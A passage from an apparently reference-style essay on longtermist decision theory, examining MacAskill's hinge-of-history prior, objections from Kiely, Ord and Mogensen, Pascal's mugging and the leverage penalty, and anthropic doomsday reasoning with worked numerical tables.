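MacAskill agreed that he should have used the harmonic mean of the possible population sizes, which is one over the average of 1/*N*, instead of the ordinary mean. But he doubted that this helped his opponents, because the higher prior comes from worlds with few people, and being the most influential person matters much less in a small world than in a large one. He thought that people who care about the long-run future should focus on worlds with a long future to influence, so he proposed assuming a large population and using one over its size as the prior. His later version of the hinge claim includes this assumption.

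The model of unknown constant risk supports him. About 97% of the 8% chance it gives comes from cases where the risk is above 1% per century. In these cases humanity lasts fewer than a hundred centuries on average, and, as Thorstad showed, making the present century perfectly safe would gain only one century in expectation. The present is then quite likely to be the most influential time left, but mostly because little time is left. If humanity were certain to die out this century whatever anyone did, this century would be the most influential of those remaining only because no others remained, and nobody could use that influence for anything.

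The corrected prior therefore isn't enough to establish the hinge claim, because a 10% chance of being the most influential matters little if almost all of it comes from worlds where not much could be gained.

### The actual and the reachable future

Kiely replied that some small worlds could have been large. Suppose that humanity will soon face a single great challenge, such as handing control of the future to a benevolent AI. If it succeeds, life will almost certainly flourish for billions of years, and if it fails, humanity will soon die out. The people in a world that fails have few successors or none, but their decisions mattered a great deal because they had the power to create a vast future. MacAskill's assumption of a large population leaves these people out.

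The dispute involves two kinds of future. The *actual* future is the one that happens, and the *reachable* future is the larger one that would have happened if a catastrophe had been avoided. When MacAskill assumes a large future, he means the actual one, but Kiely argues that what people could achieve depends on the reachable one.

In the earlier example, humanity had a 10% chance of ending this century and a 90% chance of lasting a million centuries. Suppose the danger is an engineered pandemic that better precautions would stop. If the pandemic strikes, the actual future is one century, but the reachable future was a million. Now suppose instead that the danger is a burst of radiation from space that nobody can predict or block. If the burst strikes, the reachable future is also one century. The possible lengths of the actual future and their probabilities are the same in both versions,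 so E(*N*) and E(1/*N*) are the same too. Yet people could gain almost a million centuries by preventing the pandemic, while they could do nothing about the radiation.

MacAskill is right to give little weight to worlds where even the reachable future is small. But his reason doesn't apply to worlds where a large future was reachable and didn't happen. If he assumes that humanity survives, he excludes the cases in which more effort would have prevented a catastrophe.

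Mogensen's objection that MacAskill's version of the claim leaves "zero urgency" for preventing extinction rests on the same problem. Mogensen's remedy is to call the future population astronomical only *in expectation*. This also removes the argument for a tiny prior, because the chance of being among the most influential is then the average of 1/*N* over the possible values of *N*, which can be substantial no matter how large E(*N*) is.

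### Using the hinge claim as a test

MacAskill has a better defence than the reply he gave to Kiely. Even if his version of the hinge claim is useless as a guide to action, it may still be a good test of the views that lead people to act. MacAskill observes that Parfit should have given the claim a probability above 10% unless he thought humanity was extremely likely to destroy itself. The same goes for anyone who thinks the present is decisive and humanity has a reasonable chance of getting through it. If the claim deserves a much lower probability, something must be wrong with their view.

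A view might hold that this century is more influential than every later one, and that humanity has a five in six chance of surviving it and then lasting a million centuries. If the view is true, there is a five in six chance that this century is the most influential of a million. But the self-sampling assumption gives that outcome a prior of at most one in a million. The prior for the view therefore cannot exceed 1.2 in a million, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of more than 90,000.

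Kiely's correction does not affect this limit, because the calculation concerns only worlds in which the actual future is long. Mogensen's objection does not affect it either, because the limit does not depend on assuming that humanity will survive. However, the limit weakens as the view becomes more pessimistic. If humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving the century, the prior for the view could be as high as one in 10,000.

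The same test applies to the example of the preventable pandemic. The example assumes a 10% danger now, followed by a million safe centuries, which already makes this century special. If one such danger were equally likely to fall in any of the million centuries, the chance that it falls in this one would be one in a million. Someone who accepts the example must therefore be relying on evidence about the present, perhaps about nuclear weapons or biotechnology. That is reasonable, but the 10% is then no longer a prior in MacAskill's sense, and he can fairly ask whether the evidence is strong enough.

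That evidence doesn't have to raise the probability of extinction this century from a prior of one in a million. In the model of unknown constant risk, the probability is almost 5% before considering any evidence about particular weapons or laboratories. But the combination of high risk now and very low risk for a million centuries afterwards is improbable beforehand, so defending it requires evidence that the danger will pass as well as evidence that it exists. Even if the combination remains improbable, the expected value of acting on it also depends on how much would be gained if it were true.

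### Is one in *N* right when the length is known?

All these calculations assume that, in a future of known length, each century is equally likely to be the most influential. Ord rejected this assumption in the same online discussion. Extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once, so even if every century that humanity reaches is equally likely to bring such an event, later centuries are less likely to be the one in which it first happens. Ord therefore thinks that the prior should favour early times.

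Ord used Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that humanity will die out or lock in its values this century. If something has not happened on *n* occasions and we know nothing else about its frequency, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens on the next occasion. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without dying out or locking in its values, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. But Ord prefers to measure time by the number of lives lived. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so on this measure the coming century counts as about a twentieth of human history. The chance is then about 5%, or 2.5% under a variant of the rule that he prefers.

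MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first mammals gives a very different figure from counting from the start of the information age. He also thought the rule fails for similar claims, since it would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow.

His third objection resembles the test that Kiely had applied to him. If there will be exactly three people, Laplace's rule gives the first a chance of 1/2. The second has a chance of 1/3 if the first has been passed over, and the third has a chance of 1/4 if both have. The total is

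1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4.

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so the chances should add up to 1.

Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for every superlative, but would use it when the total population is very uncertain or when an event at one time rules out the same event later. This is a good answer to the third objection. Under Laplace's rule, the missing quarter is the chance that the event happens to none of the three people. One of them must be the strongest, but it's possible that none of them lives through a value lock-in. Ord's rule gives the chance that a decisive event happens in a given period. MacAskill's gives the chance that a given period is the most influential, and some period always is, even if nothing decisive ever happens.

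The objection about the starting point is more serious. Ord's result changes from 1 in 2,002 to about 1 in 20 when he counts lives instead of years, and he conceded that choosing a prior is "a bit of an art". His 5% is too fragile to support much confidence that the present is decisive. But MacAskill's figure is also fragile, since it depends on treating every century of a long future as equally likely to be the most influential. Anyone who gives even a one in ten chance to Ord's way of setting the prior, and takes his 5% at face value, ends up with a prior of at least 0.5% for a decisive event this century, which is thousands of times higher than one in a million. However, part of that 0.5% is the chance of extinction, and only the part that comes from lock-in is compatible with the vast future in MacAskill's claim.

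## When the small chance and the large stakes cancel

A chance of one in a million looks negligible until we multiply it by a million centuries. In the two histories at the start, one century decides the fate of all the later ones. In the short history, the chance that it is ours is one in four and three later centuries are at stake, so the product is 0.75 of a century. In the long history, the chance is one in a million and 999,999 later centuries are at stake, so the product is just under one century. The stakes differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but the products differ by only a third. (The calculations below that name no author are this reference's own.)

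The same thing happens at any size. Suppose that *n* people live from now on and that *m* of them are pivotal, each able to decide whether the future goes well for everybody. For someone who knows nothing about their own place among the *n*, the self-sampling assumption gives a chance of *m/n* of being pivotal. If *n* lives are at stake, the product is

(*m/n*) × *n* = *m*.

This result does not depend on the size of the future. The same is true if *m* pivotal people share control, so that each decides the fate of *n/m* lives. The chance of being one of them is *m/n*, and the product is again one life. A larger future contains more lives to decide about, but it also contains proportionally more people who might be the ones deciding.

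Thorstad's constant-risk model has the same structure, since the risk *r* and the value of survival *v*/*r* always multiply to *v*.

### Multiply before averaging

When the length of the future is uncertain, we have to multiply the chance by the stakes for each possible length, then average the results. In the earlier case of a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance of a million centuries, the chance of being the most influential century averaged about 10% and the length about 900,000 centuries. Multiplying these averages instead would give 90,000 centuries, making the present seem astronomically important.

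But the 10% and the 900,000 centuries come from different futures. If humanity lasts one century, the chance that this century is the pivotal one is 1, and the stakes are one century, counting the present one. If humanity lasts a million centuries, the chance is one in a million and the stakes are a million centuries. The product is one century in both cases, so its average is too. Multiplying the average chance by the average stakes overstates it 90,000-fold.

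MacAskill's original prior, one over the average length of the future, is wrong, but multiplying it by the average length still gives the right product of chance and stakes, which is 1. Kiely's correction raises the chance from about one in 900,000 to 10% but does not change the product, because all of the added chance comes from a future in which only one century is at stake. The correction changes the product only if that short future could have been longer.

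### Hanson's reply to Pascal's mugger

The idea of a chance that shrinks in proportion to the stakes comes from the discussion of a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number, with four, is much larger still.

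Nearly everyone would keep the five dollars, yet a common way of setting priors seems to imply that they should pay. It favors simpler hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra binary digit, or bit, needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But a short computer program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, so adding that number to a story makes the story only slightly more complex. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks, and the sum of the expected value over all such stories never settles on a finite answer.

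The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising the power the stranger claims to have. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) quotes his comment that such outcomes may have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, a prior that makes the probability of being able to affect *n* people proportional to 1/*n*.

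*Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky's longer treatment, derives the penalty by counting. Suppose someone is "solely responsible" for an event only if the chain of causes runs through at most ten people's decisions. Then at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. Suppose also that at most ten events of similar weight can settle how a person's life goes. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/*X* chance of being solely responsible for the fate of *X* people. This is *m/n* again, with *m* = 100.

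The leverage penalty needs to be combined with a complexity penalty. If the chance of saving *N* people is exactly 1/*N*, the stranger is offering one expected life for five dollars. Someone who bargained him down to a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives would still expect to save one. Since every possible *N* adds one expected life, the total over all *N* is infinite. If more complex numbers also get lower priors, the total can be finite. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* likewise proposes a linear prior that limits what a mugger can extract, and treats the flaw in the agent's beliefs separately from the question of how to act on small chances of large payoffs.

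### What evidence does to the product

Under the leverage penalty, claiming more lives gains the stranger nothing. Offering evidence does. If evidence with a Bayes factor *K* favours the claim that someone is pivotal, their chance rises from *m/n* to

*Km*/(*n* + (*K* − 1)*m*).

When this chance is small, it is close to *Km/n*, so multiplying it by *n* gives a product close to *Km*. The table shows this product in centuries for *m* = 1.

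| Length of the future in centuries | No evidence (*K* = 1) | *K* = 100 | *K* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 91 | 909 |
| 1 million | 1 | 100 | 9,901 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Once people have evidence that they are pivotal, the length of the future matters again, up to a point. If the future is much shorter than *K* centuries, the evidence makes them nearly certain that they are pivotal, and nearly the whole future is at stake. If it is much longer than *K* centuries, additional length adds almost nothing to the expected stakes.

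So two projects that claim to protect 10¹⁶ and 10⁵⁰ lives deserve the same priority if the evidence for them is equally strong and each effort would make the same difference. This is a problem for arguments based only on the size of the future, but the expected stakes are still large. At a Bayes factor of 100, which MacAskill guessed as an upper limit, the chance multiplied by the stakes is a hundred centuries, or a trillion lives with ten billion people per century. An effort with a one in a thousand chance of making the difference would then be worth a billion lives in expectation.

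Yudkowsky worried that the penalty could make people reject good evidence. In his story, the stranger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The victim refuses, and still refuses after the stranger tears open the sky and shows him the machinery. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, he would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than anyone can take in during a lifetime. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle.

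A few days later a colleague shows the same man some simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He rejects these too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and that people alive today could prevent it. He is rejecting good physics because of a view about his own importance.

The table shows why the victim's behaviour can be more sensible than his beliefs. If the torn sky has a Bayes factor of a billion, the chance that the stranger is honest remains unimaginably small, but paying would still save about a billion lives in expectation. That is well worth five dollars, and the expected number would be the same if the stranger had named a far larger number of lives. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious because the victim pays while still practically certain that it will achieve nothing. Yudkowsky writes that if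 the sky really opened, he would pay and also conclude that his prior had been wrong. A person with well-calibrated priors should practically never see strong evidence for something they thought that improbable.

I think that last point also applies to the hinge claim. Good evidence that the present is pivotal should both multiply the odds that it is and make us less confident in the assumption of equal chances behind MacAskill's tiny prior.

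### Evidence of being an early human

The numbers in existential risk are far smaller than a googolplex. *Pascal's Muggle* supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the fate of all this depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of them is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky thinks that everyone already has this evidence. Only about 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on the original Earth, so people can tell that they are among them by looking around a room. Establishing that one is also among the perhaps 10,000 people who contribute most to a successful effort takes much less additional evidence, which a donor can get by remembering the donation.

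This shows that a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ need not be a barrier. But we can learn from looking around the room only that we are early humans, not that early humans decide the fate of the galaxies. Someone who expects the decisive choices to come ten thousand years from now would expect to see the same room. The enormous Bayes factor therefore helps only if we already have reason to think that the pivotal position comes early. Yudkowsky's reason is that the whole future depends on the first planet not destroying itself. MacAskill's question about which of the coming centuries matters most remains open.

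Yudkowsky also objects to people who accept a tiny prior without question and then find clever reasons to doubt all the evidence against it. If they doubt the evidence because they might be deluding themselves about their importance, he argues, they should also doubt that they live on Earth. The comparison is not quite fair to MacAskill, because people seldom believe wrongly that they live on Earth, but they may well often believe wrongly that they live at a turning point. If a kind of evidence often misleads people, that is a good reason to think it is weak.

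A small chance on its own is no reason to refuse to act. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of pilots, who could usually skip a briefing without harm, yet people admire them for preparing diligently for emergencies that most will never see. Yudkowsky regrets that people apply the name of his puzzle, Pascal's mugging, to any charity with high stakes, because the problem with Pascal's wager is its low probability. Tomasik still calls focusing only on the far future a mild form of Pascal's mugging. He thinks it is less likely to succeed than short-term work, though plausibly by only a few orders of magnitude.

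### Conditions for the cancellation

Evidence is only one of the things that can break the cancellation. For the product to stay at *m*, all of these have to hold:

- Nobody has evidence about who is pivotal.
- Every time is equally likely to be pivotal, whether early or late.
- Being in a pivotal position counts as evidence against a large population.
- The value of the future is proportional to the number of people in it.
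- The future that actually happens determines the stakes.

If people in a long future live lives ten times as good as ours, the stakes are ten times as large, and so is the product of the stakes and the chance of being pivotal. If there is a limit to how much value any number of lives can have, the stakes stop growing while the chance keeps falling, and the product shrinks towards zero. If the stakes grow because there are more people, the two still cancel as long as we count people rather than centuries, because a crowded later century contains both more lives and more candidates for being pivotal.

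### When early times are more likely to be pivotal

The small chance and the large stakes also don't cancel if the prior favours early times, as Ord thinks it should. One such prior makes the chance that the *t*th century is pivotal proportional to 1/*t*. It suits someone who has no idea whether to expect the pivotal time within tens, thousands or hundreds of thousands of centuries, because the pivotal time is then about as likely to fall between the 10th and 100th centuries as between the 100th and 1,000th.

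Over a million centuries, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 14.4, so the first century has a chance of about 1 in 14 of being the pivotal one. Multiplying that chance by the million centuries gives about 69,000 centuries, compared with one century when all times are equally likely. Other rates of decline give very different answers.

| Chance that the *t*th century is pivotal | Chance for the first of a million centuries | Product in centuries |
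|---|---|---|
| the same for every century | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| proportional to 1/√*t* | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| proportional to 1/*t* | 1 in 14 | 69,000 |
| proportional to 1/*t*² | 61% | 608,000 |

Laplace's rule, which Ord used, resembles the bottom row. If we apply it from the first occasion, the chance that an event first happens on the *t*th occasion is 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)).

These figures start the count with the present century, which is hard to justify without further argument. If we count from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, the present is the 2,001st century, and the 1/*t* rule gives it a chance of about 1 in 12,400 of being the most important of the next million. The product falls from 69,000 centuries to about 80. Counting from the invention of nuclear weapons restores the larger figure, but that choice relies on the claim that nuclear weapons began a new kind of danger, which is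 evidence about the present rather than a prior. MacAskill's objection about the starting point therefore applies here too, and it matters more for the product than for the chance alone.

Uncertainty about the right prior still favours acting. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the 1/*t* rule, counted from today, and 99% to treating all centuries alike gets a product of about 700 centuries. A prior that favours late times can't offset this, because it can only lower the product from one century to zero, while an early-weighted prior can raise it by tens of thousands of centuries.

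### The button and the duds

The leverage penalty follows from the self-sampling assumption, but under the self-indication assumption the size of the future can matter again. Suppose a world is equally likely to contain ten people or a million, and in either case one person holds a button that will save everyone. Before anyone checks whether they have the button, a person's chance of holding it multiplied by the number of lives it would save is 1 in both worlds, under either assumption.

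Now suppose you look and find the button. Under the self-sampling assumption, this is strong evidence for the small world, because one person in ten has a button there, compared with one in a million in the large world. The odds are then 100,000 to 1 that the world is small, and pressing the button saves about 20 lives in expectation. Under the self-indication assumption, the large world starts out 100,000 times as likely as the small one because it contains 100,000 times as many people. Finding the button cancels this advantage, so the two worlds are equally likely, and pressing the button saves about 500,000 lives in expectation.

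*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* argues that anyone who values lives in proportion to their number should side with the self-indication assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that the world has one person or two, and everyone may bet on which it is. If two people exist, both win by betting on the larger world, so everyone should follow a rule of accepting odds of up to 2 to 1 on that world. Similarly, if people could agree beforehand on a rule for whoever finds the button, they would value pressing it at the average of ten and a million lives. A button-holder who applies the leverage penalty would break that rule, because they would refuse to press the button if it required a personal sacrifice worth more than about 20 lives.

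This seems to me a serious objection to the penalty as a general principle, but it assumes that nobody else finds anything resembling a button. Suppose that one in every thousand people without the real button finds a dud that looks identical. In the large world there are about 1,000 duds, so following the rule takes 1,001 presses to save a million lives, or 999 lives per press. With a billion people, it still saves only about 1,000 lives per press, because the number of duds grows with the population. The size of the world again cancels out, and the lives saved per press depend on the Bayes factor, which is 1,000 because someone with the real button is 1,000 times more likely than anyone else to find one in their hands.

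Tomasik defends roughly this result without assuming a leverage penalty. A universe with enough computing power to hold *N* people can also hold a number of fakes proportional to *N*, where someone only seems to control *N* lives because of a simulation, prank or hallucination. The chance that someone who seems to control *N* lives really does is then about *k/N* for some constant *k*, so the expected value stays finite however large *N* is. He applies this to people who seem to live on Earth just before a future of perhaps 10⁵² people. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of early history, most people in this position are in simulations and have no such future to influence. Even so, he roughly calculates that work on the far future is several orders of magnitude more important than short-term help.

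How much this dilutes our leverage depends on how many such simulations exist, and nobody has good evidence about that. Yudkowsky allows that there might be 10²⁰ of them for every real early Earth, which would weaken our influence enormously, but he points out that the leverage penalty does not require anyone to believe this when the stakes are only 10⁸⁰. Without simulations, false alarms about the hinge of history come mainly from human error, and their number would grow with the length of the future only if each generation kept making that error.

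*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* raises a problem for both sides. For every large world full of people who meet fake muggers, one can imagine a larger one in which many people meet real muggers, and a still larger one in which all the muggers are fake. The verdict changes each time and never settles, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The self-indication assumption also fails to give definite probabilities if the expected population is infinite. The article concludes that value cannot simply be proportional to the number of lives. A limit on the size of the future would also stop the sequence, so the problem is less pressing for existential risk than for claims about other universes.

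The penalty also has to describe something real because, as Yudkowsky notes, a prior affects what people believe as well as what they do. A convenient effect on decisions therefore isn't enough to justify it. The best match he can find is a collection of all possible universes, each with a fixed amount of reality that its parts have to share, though he admits to being confused about what this would mean. The narrower claim that one person in *n* is unlikely to be the pivotal one doesn't depend on this picture, since it follows from counting.

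### When a short future could have been long

In the case with a 10% chance that humanity ends this century, the short future added only one century to the stakes. If the danger is the preventable pandemic, however, a million centuries were reachable. Suppose that additional effort has a chance *q* of making the difference in the cases where humanity would otherwise die out. The expected gain from that effort is then

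10% × *q* × 1,000,000 = 100,000*q* centuries.

If *q* is one in a thousand, the gain is 100 centuries. For the unstoppable burst of radiation, *q* is zero, so there is no gain.

If *q* is close to 1, the gain is close to the 90,000 centuries found by multiplying the two averages. That multiplication combines a chance that comes almost entirely from the short future with stakes that come from the long one. This is a mistake if the short future could never have been long, but it is roughly right if only a preventable disaster made it short.

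The gain depends on knowing that the danger falls in this century. If the danger were equally likely to fall in any of the million centuries, the gain would drop from 100,000*q* centuries to 0.1*q* centuries. The reachable future therefore makes the stakes large again only for someone with evidence that the danger is here now and that a long, safe period would follow it.

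## Whether our importance is evidence that the future is short

Suppose someone has evidence that humanity is in danger now, that people alive today can reduce the danger, and that a long, safe period would follow. Mogensen argues in *Doomsday rings twice* that this combination is a reason to expect extinction. People alive today would be an extraordinarily special few if humanity survives the danger, but much less special if it dies out. Anyone who starts out thinking they are unlikely to be special should therefore shift some of their confidence from survival to extinction.

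MacAskill noticed the same coincidence and concluded that people today are probably not so influential. Mogensen shows that someone could instead keep believing in their influence and stop believing that the future will be long.

### From 95% to 1.9%

Mogensen ranks people by importance. A person's importance is how much their most consequential possible action would change the whole of history, for better or worse, in expectation given their evidence. Like MacAskill's measure of influence, importance depends on what people could knowingly do, whether or not they do it.

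He then compares two histories. In the short one, humanity dies out during the time of perils, after 100 billion people have lived. In the long one, humanity survives, and 100 trillion people live in total. In both, ten billion people live during the time of perils. They are the only people as important as we are, because nothing later people can do matters as much.

The important people make up 10% of everyone in the short history and 0.01% of everyone in the long one. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person is therefore 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if the history is short. Suppose someone is 95% confident in the long history (odds of 19 to 1) based on ordinary evidence about weapons, diseases and so on. Learning that they are important divides those odds by 1,000, to 0.019 to 1, so their confidence in the long history falls to about 1.9%.

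This rise in the probability of early extinction is a doomsday shift, because it comes from treating one's place in history as a random draw. It doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even someone who began 99.9% sure of the long history would end up giving the two histories equal odds. Harris calculates that if 200 billion people lived in the short history, the probability of extinction would still rise from 5% to about 96%. The number of important people makes no difference if it is the same in both histories.

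### The ordinary doomsday argument

Mogensen's argument descends from one by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, which uses birth rank instead of importance. Mogensen uses an estimate that about 60 billion people were born before us. A randomly chosen person has a 1 in 100 billion chance of having exactly our birth rank in the short history, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance in the long one. The ratio is again 1,000, so confidence in the long history again falls from 95% to 1.9%.

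A thought experiment in Bostrom (2001), *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, shows the reasoning in a simple case. A machine creates one person in the first of a hundred cells, then tosses a fair coin. It stops if the coin lands tails, and creates one person in each of the other 99 cells if it lands heads. You wake in a cell and find that it is number 1. Under the self-sampling assumption, you had a 1% chance of being in that cell if the coin landed heads, so you should now be about 99% sure that it landed tails.

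The self-indication assumption reverses this, as it did for the person who found the button. It first makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, and the number on the door then cancels this. Likewise, it first raises the odds of a long human history 1,000-fold, and our early birth rank cancels the increase, so confidence in the long history stays at 95%.

Bostrom has also objected that the doomsday argument works only if we and our distant descendants belong to the same reference class of observers, and they may think too differently from us for that. Mogensen isn't persuaded, because he thinks this objection would threaten ordinary inductive reasoning as well. Anyone who reasons from how often something happens has to choose a class of cases to count, and often has no perfect way to choose it.

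### Why Mogensen thinks importance is different

A well-known problem with the self-indication assumption is that it can justify confidence that seems absurd. In one thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them. She argues that because she exists, the theory with more observers must be a trillion times more likely.

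Mogensen builds on a partial defence by the philosopher Bradley Monton. The philosopher in the thought experiment knows not only that she exists but also that she occupies a particular place and time, which she can call "here now". Exactly one observer is at that place and time on either theory. If there are a trillion times as many observers, any given observer is a trillion times less likely to be the one there. This cancels the boost from the self-indication assumption, so the physicists can go ahead with their experiment.

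But the defence seems to bring back the ordinary doomsday argument. If knowing our location already cancels the boost, our birth rank divides the odds of the long history by 1,000 with nothing to offset it.

Mogensen answers that once we know our location, our birth rank gives no further support to the short history, because the location "screens off" the rank. If we already know that a witness described a mugger in a blue jumper, we learn nothing from being told that the witness described either a blue jumper or a green elephant. Our location can count as evidence for the short history only if somebody occupies it in both histories. It must therefore come before the histories diverge, so we know that we were born before everyone who exists only in the long history. Our exact birth rank favours the short history no more than this fact does, so learning the rank adds nothing.

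He argues that this objection doesn't apply to importance, because we can't tell from the thought "I am here now" whether we are more important than the people who would exist only in the long history. Our importance is therefore new evidence. We have already used the boost from the self-indication assumption to offset the evidence from our location, so using it again to offset our importance would count it twice.

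### Does importance add anything?

This reasoning fails in Mogensen's own model. In both histories, the first 100 billion people exist and ten billion of them live through the perils. Someone who knows only that they are among the first 100 billion has a 10% chance of being important, whether or not humanity survives. Learning that they are important therefore gives them no evidence about which history they are in.

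Once we know we are early, a further fact about us is evidence only if early people are more likely to have it in one history than in the other. Mogensen is right that being early doesn't entail being important, but this doesn't make our importance further evidence. Being early doesn't entail having a birth rank of 60 billion either, and he agrees that the exact rank adds no evidence.

Without that requirement, almost any fact about modern life would be evidence that humanity will go extinct. Suppose that a billion people ever own petrol cars, all of them before the perils end. They make up 1% of the people in the short history and 0.001% of those in the long one, and "I am here now" doesn't entail owning a car. By Mogensen's reasoning, someone who learned that they own a petrol car would have to lower their confidence in humanity's survival from 95% to 1.9%.

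He adds that the order of discovery matters. He thinks that if we learned of our importance before our location, the boost would offset the importance, and the location would then produce the shift. But every important person in his model is also an early one, so learning our location after that would add nothing. Whichever we learn first, there is only one shift, and the self-indication assumption cancels it. Mogensen also allows that knowing our location under a more informative description, such as "on Earth during the time of perils", might screen off our importance. This is a large concession because anyone worried by his argument knows their location under that description.

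In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) reaches the same conclusion about the ordinary doomsday argument without relying on the self-indication assumption. He holds that people who know who and when they are should match their confidence to the known chances. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity ends after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance that it lasts for 100 quadrillion. Someone who learns that they are the 70 billionth person should still give each outcome a probability of 1/2.

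He derives this from the principle he applies to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes without knowing the day, Thomas says, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, which is like our learning that we live early in history, she should return to 1/2.

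Thomas also gives a general rule for how confident we should be in a history, given that we have some property. Our confidence should be the known chance of that history, times the expected number of people with the property in that history, divided by the overall expected number of people with the property. In Mogensen's model, the expected number is ten billion in each history, so if the known chance of survival is 95%, our confidence in survival stays at 95%.

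The rule applies only to known chances, and nobody knows humanity's chance of survival. The rule also requires someone who doesn't yet know their birth rank to be about a million times more confident in the larger population than in the smaller one. Thomas accepts this implication because someone with essentially no idea who or when they are is in such a strange position that we shouldn't expect familiar answers.

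Mogensen's argument would work if he changed one part of his model. He fixes in advance that the important people are the ones who live through the perils. Suppose instead that we divide history into groups of ten billion people, and that each group is equally likely to be the one with the most power over the future. The short history has ten groups and the long one has 10,000, so the chance that our group, the tenth, has the most power is 1 in 10 in the short history and 1 in 10,000 in the long one. Learning that our group has the most power would therefore divide the odds of the long history by 1,000, even for someone who already knew their birth rank.

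That version depends on the assumption of equal chances that Ord rejected. Suppose that the chance for the *t*th group is proportional to 1/*t*, counting from the first humans. Learning that our group is the powerful one then divides the odds of the long history by only about 3.3, and confidence in it falls from 95% to 85%. (These figures are this reference's own.)

The 95% may also already take into account the fact that the decisive period is now. Someone who arrived at it by studying the present dangers and the reasons to expect safety afterwards would be counting that fact twice if they then lowered their confidence because of it. Mogensen's conclusion is therefore only as strong as the case for treating all periods alike, which was also the weak point of MacAskill's prior.

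### Ways out for those who accept the shift

Mogensen doesn't think his argument forces anyone to expect extinction. The shift depends on our importance being much rarer in the long history than in the short one, and he considers three beliefs that might make it less rare there.

One possibility is that the risk never falls, so that most people who ever live face about as much danger as we do. If it stayed at 15% a century, which Mogensen finds plausible for the present century, humanity would have a more than 50% chance of dying out within 450 years and a more than 99% chance within 3,000, so we couldn't be confident of a long future.

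Another possibility is that the risk falls soon but returns much later. The stars will stop shining after about 10¹⁴ years, and after about 10⁴⁰ years the decay of protons will make carbon-based life impossible. If enough people are alive as these limits approach, the average risk that people face across all of history might be close to ours. Mogensen replies that facing a danger is different from having power over it. It may be impossible to prevent the end of the stars, and even people who survived it would almost certainly save many orders of magnitude fewer future lives than people can save now, so we would still be unusually important.

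The remaining belief is that we have far less power over the future than we suppose. Perhaps whatever one person does gets lost in slow institutions and complicated networks of causes. Mogensen compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come down. If we are that powerless, our importance is ordinary, and it gives us no reason to expect extinction. He is unsure whether to accept the shift or revise our beliefs about our power, but leans towards revising them.

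The revision would have to be drastic. Suppose that an ordinary person in the long history can do about as much good as saving ten lives. Because about 100 trillion lives depend on humanity's survival, we are no more important than that person only if each of us can change the chance of survival by at most one in ten trillion. If everyone's efforts simply add up, the ten billion people who live through the perils could together change it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That is easy to believe about an unstoppable asteroid, but hard to believe about nuclear war or engineered diseases, which can happen only if people cause them.

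A few people, such as heads of government and leading scientists, may instead hold most of the power. Most of us would then be ordinary, but those few would be even more important than Mogensen supposes, and his argument would apply to them.

Mogensen is unsure whether efforts to prevent extinction would still be a high priority once we had revised our beliefs about our power. If our importance fell just far enough to be ordinary, such efforts would do about as much good as other good deeds, rather than astronomically more.

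### What the shift does to the value of an act

Suppose that an act raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, as judged before any doomsday shift. Survival adds 99.9 trillion people in Mogensen's model, so without the shift the act gains about 1 trillion people in expectation. The shift turns a prior chance of survival *p* into

*p*/(1,000 − 999*p*).

The table applies this formula to the chances before and after the act, then multiplies the difference by 99.9 trillion. The figures are this reference's own calculations, and they apply the shift *after* the act has changed the chance.

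| Prior chance of survival, without and with the act | The same chances after the shift | Expected gain in people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 0.100% and 0.104% | 4 billion |
| 95% and 96% | 1.9% and 2.3% | 480 billion |
| 98% and 99% | 4.7% and 9.0% | 4.3 trillion |
| 99% and 100% | 9.0% and 100% | 91 trillion |

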